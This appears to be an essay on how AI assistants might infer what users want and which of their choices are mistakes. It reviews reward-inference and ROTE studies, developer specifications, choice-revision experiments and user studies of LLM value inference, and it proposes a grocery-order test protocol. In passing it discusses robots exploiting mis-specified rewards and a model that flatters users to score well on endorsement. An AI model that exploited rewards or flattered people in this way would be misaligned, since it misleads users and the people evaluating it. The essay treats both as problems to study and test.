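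The main experiments used a simulated robot arm. In one, the demonstrator gestured toward where an object should go but never picked it up. The program inferred rewards from these gestures, and a second program trained on those rewards closed 82 percent of the distance to the goal on average. Training on the true rewards closed 90 percent, and methods that imitate the demonstrator closed none. Other demonstrators always reached for the wrong place, which in the extreme case was the target's mirror image. The first program still did well because it had learned from the labeled examples how to correct for the error.

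Labels can therefore rule out the mirror image, which an observer can't do from behavior alone, but the program needed a lot of them. For the harder task, it practiced on 1,280 goals, with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 labeled situations for each. With 80 goals, and demonstrators who circled the wrong place, performance fell from 0.78 to 0.50 on a scale where 1 means reaching the goal. When the labels didn't cover every situation the robot might get into, the program sometimes inferred rewards that peaked in the wrong places, which the robot could exploit. Soares had the same concern about language models' judgments of what is good.

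The paper also reports nearly perfect scores on an older benchmark of simulated agents, some of them biased, in small grid worlds. In all these tests, the rewards came from the simulator. The paper says that extending the method to cases where someone has to estimate the rewards is an important open problem.

For the woman's dinners, a researcher could create known rewards by paying volunteers \$5 for each salad they order. Some would order cake anyway, and the program could learn what their lapses look like. But volunteers who fail to earn \$5 at noon may not behave like a tired woman who breaks a diet at home. The method assumes they do, and nobody can check that assumption without knowing what she wants.

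### Prediction without preferences

Some recent systems don't try to infer what people want. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that much everyday behavior follows a script. You can predict that a pedestrian will wait for the green light without knowing where they are going. The researchers' system, ROTE, has a language model write many short programs that could have produced what a person did, then uses Bayes' rule to find the most likely ones. In a simple game about moving blocks, it predicted people's actions as accurately as other people did. It also outperformed AutoToM, a system that infers beliefs and goals in much the same way as Gelpí and colleagues' method.

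ROTE's success is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's claim that simplicity can't reveal preferences. Jha and colleagues favor shorter programs and cite a theory that the shortest explanation predicts best. But the program "if a director asks for help, work on Saturday" predicts the weekend worker's behavior equally well whether he wants promotion or can't say no. An assistant could use ROTE to predict whether he will be at home, but would need another method to decide whether to help him stay home.

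### What developers tell their assistants

Developers also publish general instructions about how their assistants should interpret users. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behavior the company wants from its Claude models, and is used in their training. According to Anthropic, being helpful should reflect care for people's "deep interests and intentions", rather than naive instruction-following or pleasing the user. It also wants Claude to treat users as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them. These two aims usually agree. When the woman orders cake at eleven at night, Claude can follow both by considering whether she is trying to diet and respecting her answer.

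OpenAI (2025) gives a more procedural instruction in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models. An assistant that takes actions should consider which of them depend on its assumptions about the user's intent and goals, and ask clarifying questions as appropriate. In OpenAI's example of a misunderstanding, a user says "clean up my desktop" and loses all their files.

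As in the dinner example, an assistant needs to resolve only the uncertainties that would change what it does. If the weekend worker asks for a draft email volunteering for Saturday, the assistant can write it without knowing his motives, since he can delete it. If he has authorized the assistant to answer the director for him, it should learn his motives before replying.

In a post introducing an earlier version of the Spec, OpenAI wrote that models should work to understand users' goals, clarify assumptions, give critical feedback when appropriate, and help users make their own best decisions without steering them toward an agenda. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a further update on August 18, 2026. The listed changes include clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises and a new section on being clear about capabilities and limits, but none is specifically about inferring intent.

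These documents are evidence of how the companies want their models to behave, not of how the models actually behave. Anthropic writes that training is difficult and that Claude's behavior might not always reflect the constitution. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a target its models do not yet meet perfectly. *Our approach to the Model Spec* also presents the Spec as a public reference people can use to understand and criticize the company's approach.

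Researchers have begun to measure how closely models follow such documents. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models with 2,360 prompts based on guidelines from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and used language models to judge the responses. It also found signs that the exact wording of some guidelines was at fault. These results concern adherence to guidelines in general. A judge can check whether an assistant asked the weekend worker a question before replying to the director, but not whether the assistant was right about what he wanted. If the judge has learned the same folk psychology as the assistant, it may approve of the same wrong guess.

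## Testing attributed mistakes against people's own endorsement

A second language model may share the assistant's errors about the weekend worker, so we could ask him instead. Under reflective endorsement, his considered answer is the standard. But people also agree because they are polite, tired or confused, and a test has to distinguish those answers from considered ones. Researchers who study how people choose between gambles have worked on this problem for more than fifty years.

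### Arguing people out of a choice

Slovic and Tversky's 1974 experiment used choices like those in the Allais paradox, where many people take a certain \$1 million in the first choice and a 10 percent chance of \$5 million in the second. Both options include an 89 percent chance of \$1 million in the first choice and an 89 percent chance of nothing in the second. Under the sure-thing principle, people should ignore whatever the two options have in common. The rest is the same in both choices, so anyone who follows the principle takes the safer option both times or the riskier option both times.

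Slovic and Tversky asked 29 people to choose, then gave those who had broken the rule an argument for following it and those who had followed it an argument for breaking it. When the participants chose again, few changed their minds, and breaking the rule was still the most common pattern.

The gambles were imaginary and the group was small. When other economists repeated the experiment with 147 people who chose for real money, 41 percent broke the rule before reading an argument and 41 percent broke it afterward. But 32 of the 60 people who broke the rule at first switched to following it, and 33 of the 87 who followed it at first switched to breaking it.

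If those economists had argued only for the rule, they would have seen 53 percent of the people who broke it change their minds, and might have concluded that most violations were mistakes. But they also argued against the rule, and found that people were willing to give up choices that followed it too. An assistant that explains to the woman why her cake was a lapse, and counts her agreement as confirmation, hasn't tested whether she would also agree with the opposite argument.

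### Asking about the rule first

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried to avoid this problem by finding out which rules people wanted to follow before showing them any violations. They define a mistake as a violation that a person would not maintain after fully understanding what the rule and their own choices imply, which is close to defining it as a choice the person would not endorse on reflection.

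Their main experiment had 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, and six rules. One was transitivity, which requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. The researchers explained each rule with colored circles that stood for unknown gambles paying up to \$30. Participants could let the rule make a choice for them or choose for themselves, and the decision could affect what they earned. They also saw the opposite of each rule. The opposite of transitivity picks C over A for someone who prefers A to B and B to C.

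On average, about 85 percent of participants adopted each sensible rule and about 10 percent adopted its opposite. They then made 33 choices between gambles, which the researchers had selected because people tend to break the rules when choosing between them. Participants who had adopted a rule broke it about as often as those who had not. Finally, the researchers showed participants every conflict between their adopted rules and their choices. For each one, participants could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

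The researchers later ran a shorter version online with 500 people. It covered only independence, a more general form of the sure-thing principle. Independence requires that a person's preference between two gambles stay the same when each is mixed with the same third gamble.

| Conflict with | Number of conflicts | Changed the choices | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
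| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Their opposites | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Opposite of independence | 29 | 24% | 28% | 38% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

(In the remaining cases, participants did both or changed their choices in a way that still broke the rule.)

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations of these rules are often mistakes by people's own standards, which is a reasonable reading for the six rules taken together. People changed their choices to fit a sensible rule 47 percent of the time and an absurd one 20 percent, so a general willingness to obey rules explains less than half of the revisions. The people who adopted an absurd rule may have been unusually confused or compliant, but the gap remained among participants who had adopted both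 a rule and its opposite. They changed their choices to fit the sensible rule in 40 percent of conflicts and the absurd one in 19 percent.

The evidence on independence is much weaker. The gap was 10 points in the laboratory, with only 29 conflicts involving the opposite rule, and it disappeared online. Without the opposite rule for comparison, the online figure of 31 percent would have looked like people correcting their mistakes. Nielsen and Rehbeck suspect that online participants paid less attention. That is plausible, but an assistant's users would probably be answering on their phones and may be just as inattentive.

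The online participants also took a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether people check the first answer that comes to mind. Those who scored below average changed their choices to fit the independence rule in 36 percent of conflicts and dropped the rule in 17 percent. Those who scored above average did the two about equally often, changing their choices in 27 percent and dropping the rule in 30 percent. Revising a choice is therefore not always a sign of careful thought.

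The conflicts that people left alone are also hard to interpret. Of the six rules, participants most often adopted stochastic dominance, which picks a gamble if it gives a better chance of beating any given amount of money. Ninety percent wanted to follow it, but they changed their choices in only 29 percent of conflicts with it, the lowest rate for any rule. They may have valued something the rule ignores, or may not have understood the explanation of what they had done. Some were probably tired. In a version of the experiment that charged participants \$1 to make a choice themselves, they left 33 percent of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65 percent at the last.

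Fatigue is also why Nielsen and Rehbeck did not ask people to reconsider choices that already fitted the rules. Their experiment therefore can't show how many of those choices people would have changed if asked. They included absurd rules as a control, but a test of an assistant also has to include a control in which people reconsider choices that were not mistakes.

*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) counts only a handful of experiments on whether people regard their violations of decision rules as mistakes. It contrasts Nielsen and Rehbeck's approach, in which people endorse abstract rules before they see their violations, with confronting people directly with those violations. The abstract approach makes it harder for an experimenter to impose a rule, but people may endorse a rule without foreseeing what it implies. For example, the woman may have endorsed "I want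 to eat healthily" without thinking of birthdays.

Researchers can also tell people less about their possible mistakes. Nielsen and Rehbeck describe studies that showed people their earlier decisions and let them choose again, without mentioning any rule. In a survey about retirement savings, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball told people that they had answered equivalent questions differently, but did not state the principle those answers violated. Telling people less reduces the pressure to agree, but it also gives them less information, so their second answer is not clearly better than their first.

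### People judging what a model inferred about them

In these experiments, economists supplied the rules. An assistant would instead have to infer from ordinary behavior what a person values and where they went wrong, and the person would have to judge those inferences. Recent studies have asked people to judge what language models inferred about them, but only about their values and facts about them, not their mistakes.

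In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people chat for about a month with Day, a chatbot built on Claude Sonnet 4. They instructed Day to talk like a curious friend and did not mention values in the instructions. Participants sent an average of 159 messages about their jobs, friends, dinners and worries. They also completed a 57-item questionnaire on 19 values, such as tradition, achievement and caring for nature. A language model then read each person's chats and answered the same questionnaire on their behalf, giving its reasons.

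The model's answers matched people's own exactly 30 percent of the time and came within one point on the six-point scale 64 percent of the time. Two people answering at random would come within one point of each other 44 percent of the time. When participants compared charts of the two sets of answers without knowing which was which, 15 of the 20 preferred the chart based on their own answers and five preferred the model's.

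Only five people are involved, but their reasons are informative. One had misread some of the survey questions and thought the model had understood them correctly. Another said that Koreans tend to choose the middle of a scale, and that she would be more opinionated if she answered again. Both reasons show that a questionnaire is an imperfect record of what someone thinks, so the model can disagree with a person's answers without either being wrong about that person's values. Neither reason shows that the model knew the person's values better than the person did.

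In other cases, people changed their accounts of themselves. One doctoral student had rated the importance of living in a secure and stable country 5 out of 6. The model rated it 2 because he had never mentioned the subject. After reading this explanation, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." Yun and colleagues call this automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. His silence was weak evidence that he didn't care, since few people discuss national security with a friendly chatbot.

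A historian had rated caring for nature at 5, and the model rated it at 2. She thought the lower rating was fair because she cared about nature but did little to help it. This looks more like reflection, since she supported the rating with something about her own life. It also shows how an apparent correction can change the question from what she cares about to what she acts on.

Other participants rejected the model's account. One had said that he cared about being wealthy, but the model inferred otherwise, partly because he had eaten a cheap kebab for lunch. He called this "super forced". The model also inferred that avoiding shame was one of the strongest values of a woman who had joked about being embarrassed to exist, but she told the researchers that she didn't much care what others thought of her. She may have been right, or the inference may have captured something she couldn't see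 in herself. The study had no independent evidence to settle which.

Participants also rated short answers that a model had written in their voice, again without knowing how it had produced them. On personal questions, answers based on their chats averaged 4.8 out of 6 for sounding like them, and answers based on random values averaged 3.7. Some people gave the random-value answers middling scores because those answers were pleasant or general enough to suit anyone. People could agree with an attribution such as "you were tired and chose what was easy" for the same reason.

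After the study, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values. Yun and colleagues say that they measured people's perceptions, not the model's accuracy, and that its explanations may have persuaded people as well as informed them. The participants were young, with an average age of 23, and many were changing country, course or career. The study did not check a month later whether the doctoral student still agreed that he didn't care about his country's security.

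People's comfort with an inference is a poor guide to whether they think it is true. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026), people were comfortable with 66 percent of the inferences they considered accurate and 27 percent of those they considered extremely inaccurate. Overall, comfort and perceived accuracy were weakly correlated, at 0.26. Accuracy may have made people more comfortable, but the same participants rated both, so they may also have been more willing to call an inference accurate if they liked it.

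People can also agree that a statement about them is accurate and still be uncomfortable with it. In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025), a system monitored what people did on their computers and produced statements about them. People readily confirmed factual statements but were conflicted about statements that judged their values or skills, even ones they had labeled correct. One said they would hide the statements about ability. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) asks separately whether an inference is accurate, whether it is meaningful, whether it would be useful for the system to know and whether the person is comfortable with it. It also asks whether people would let other services use the inference to act for them, for example in drafting an email. The weekend worker might confirm that he seeks status and still not want his assistant to act on it.

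Some researchers avoid inferring values altogether. *Values in the Wild* (2025) used a model to collect people's values from real conversations, but to protect their privacy it recorded only values they had stated explicitly. This method is unlikely to persuade anyone to accept a new account of themselves, but it can't reveal a conflict between what people say they value and what they do.

### A protocol for attributed mistakes

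A test of attributed mistakes could combine the gamble experiments' attention to revision with the newer studies' use of everyday behavior. Suppose that fifty people let researchers see a month of their grocery orders. The test would then run as follows:

1. The researchers collect orders that people have already placed and paid for, so that nobody was choosing with the test in mind.
2. A language model flags the orders that it considers mistakes. For each, it records what went wrong and what the person would rather have ordered. The researchers lock these records before anyone asks the person about the orders.
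3. For each flagged order, the researchers pick an unflagged order by the same person as a control, matched for price, time of day and type of food.
4. A writer who doesn't know which orders the model flagged prepares two short cases for each one, that it was a mistake and that it was what the person wanted. The person reads both, in random order, without knowing which orders were flagged.
5. The person can revise the order, keep it while agreeing that it was a mistake, or reject the claim that it was a mistake. A revision changes what arrives next week, so agreeing just to be polite has a cost. Anyone who agrees that there was a mistake picks the reason from a list that includes the model's.
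6. Several weeks later, the researchers show the person the same orders without the arguments or the earlier answers, and ask again.

Here is an invented example in which each person judges two flagged orders and two controls, making 100 of each.

| | Flagged orders | Controls | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised at first | 60 | 25 | 35 |
| Withdrawn weeks later | 15 | 5 | |
| Still revised | 45 | 20 | 25 |

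People also revised 25 of the control orders, which the model had considered sound, so the flag accounts for 35 of the 60 points. The 60 alone would make the model look right more often than not. Subtracting withdrawn revisions from both groups reduces the difference to 25 points. Subtracting them only from the flagged orders would reduce it to 20 and make the model look worse than it was, because people also withdrew revisions to the controls.

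If the 200 orders were unrelated, the 95 percent margin of error on the 25 points would be about 12 points either way. But orders by the same person are related, so a real study would have to account for that and would probably need more people.

The 25 points are also not the share of flagged orders that were mistakes. Let $m$ be that share and $r$ the probability that a person lastingly revises a real mistake. Suppose that none of the controls were mistakes, so that people lastingly revise 20 percent of sound orders too. Then

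$$rm + 0.20\,(1-m) = 0.45, \quad \text{so} \quad m = \frac{0.25}{r - 0.20}$$

If people always recognize their mistakes, $r$ is 1 and the model was right about 31 percent of the orders it flagged. If they recognize only half of them, $r$ is 0.5 and the model was right about 83 percent. The same result could therefore come from a mediocre model whose users recognize their mistakes or a good model whose users often miss them.

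An assistant that aims to order what the person would endorse on reflection can use the result without knowing which of these is true. The chance that the person would not endorse the order is about 0.45 for a flagged order and about 0.20 for an unflagged order like the controls. Under the thresholds from the dinner example, asking is worthwhile when this chance is between 0.25 and 0.75, so the assistant should ask about flagged orders, leave the others alone, and cancel nothing on its own.

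### Four ways to get the wrong answer

The doctoral student who gave up his view about national security may have deferred to the machine. Hiding the flags prevents some of this deference, but a real assistant would show people its flags. To measure how much that adds, the researchers could show a second group which orders the model had flagged. If the lasting gap were 25 points when the flags were hidden and 50 when people could see them, half of the apparent agreement in the second group would come from seeing the flags.

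Persuasion is a separate problem, because a good argument can change someone's mind even if they don't know who wrote it. In the repeated version of Slovic and Tversky's experiment, a single opposing argument changed many people's choices in both directions. Presenting both sides helps only if the two cases are equally strong. The model might write better arguments for its own attributions of mistakes, so the protocol has someone who hasn't seen the flags write both sides. Strangers could also rate the strength of the arguments beforehand. A third group could judge their own orders without reading any arguments, which would show how much of the gap depends on the arguments.

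People could agree with an account because it flatters them, even when the arguments are balanced. The weekend worker will more readily accept "you can't refuse a request" than "you wanted the directors to notice you", although both explain working that Saturday. A model that had learned to side with its users would favor the more flattering attributions and score well on endorsement. Researchers could have strangers rate how flattering each account is, then check whether people still endorse the model's accounts more often than equally flattering alternatives. They should also ask people separately whether an account is true and whether they are comfortable with it, so that people can call an account accurate even if they dislike it.

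The hardest mistakes to test are the ones people can't recognize. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers would have rejected the correct explanation of why they chose the stockings on the right. The participants who endorsed stochastic dominance but kept gambles that violated it had even read an explanation of the conflict. In the grocery test, a model that correctly identified such mistakes would lose points. Asking again weeks later wouldn't help, because people can be consistently wrong about themselves, so only evidence from outside the person's own account can reveal these mistakes.

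### Who was wrong

When a person disagrees with a model, endorsement alone can't show which is wrong, though some patterns of results point more clearly to one or the other.

| Result | Counts against |
|---|---|
| People revise flagged orders no more often than controls | The model's flags |
| The gap disappears when people answer again weeks later | The model's flags |
| People agree that there was a mistake but pick a different reason | The model's explanation |
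| One person revises nearly everything, though others distinguish flags from controls | That person's answers |
| A person denies that something affects their choices, and an experiment shows that it does | That person's self-understanding |
| A person agrees that it was a mistake and keeps the order | Neither, without further evidence |

The first result counts against the model only if people can recognize the kind of mistake it flagged. Researchers could check this by including some mistakes that nobody disputes, such as ordering twenty lemons when you meant to buy two. If people correct those mistakes but ignore the ones the model flagged, the model is probably at fault. The test has failed if they miss the undisputed mistakes too, because they are not paying attention.

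A useful test would compare the language model with a simple rule that flags every order placed after ten at night. If people lastingly revised the orders the rule flagged as often as those the model chose, the model might still be right, but its knowledge of people's motives would have made it no better than the rule at finding mistakes.

Endorsing two opposing accounts also counts against a person's answers, but only if the accounts can't both be true. The doctoral student who accepted the model's view of his patriotism also gave top marks to an answer written in his own voice and to one written to express the opposite values. He said they weren't contradictory, and he may be right, since each could describe a different side of him. But if he endorsed both "I was too tired to cook" and "I had plenty of energy and wanted cake" as explanations of the same evening, at least one endorsement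 would have to be wrong.

An experiment on the person's own choices can provide stronger evidence. Suppose the model attributes the woman's cake orders to the app listing cake first, and she denies that this matters. With her permission, the app could list cake first on twenty randomly chosen evenings and last on twenty others. If she orders cake on 14 of the evenings when it is listed first and 5 of the evenings when it is listed last, she was probably wrong about what influences her. If she orders it equally often either way, the model's explanation loses most of its support, even if she had found it convincing.

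This experiment tests a claim about causes, so it can't show whether ordering the cake was a mistake. When she sees the results, she might ask the app to list salad first from now on, because she doesn't want the order of a menu to affect what she eats. Or she might say that she enjoys cake whenever she has it and doesn't mind what reminded her of it. In the second case, she was wrong about why she ordered the cake, and the model was wrong to call it a mistake.
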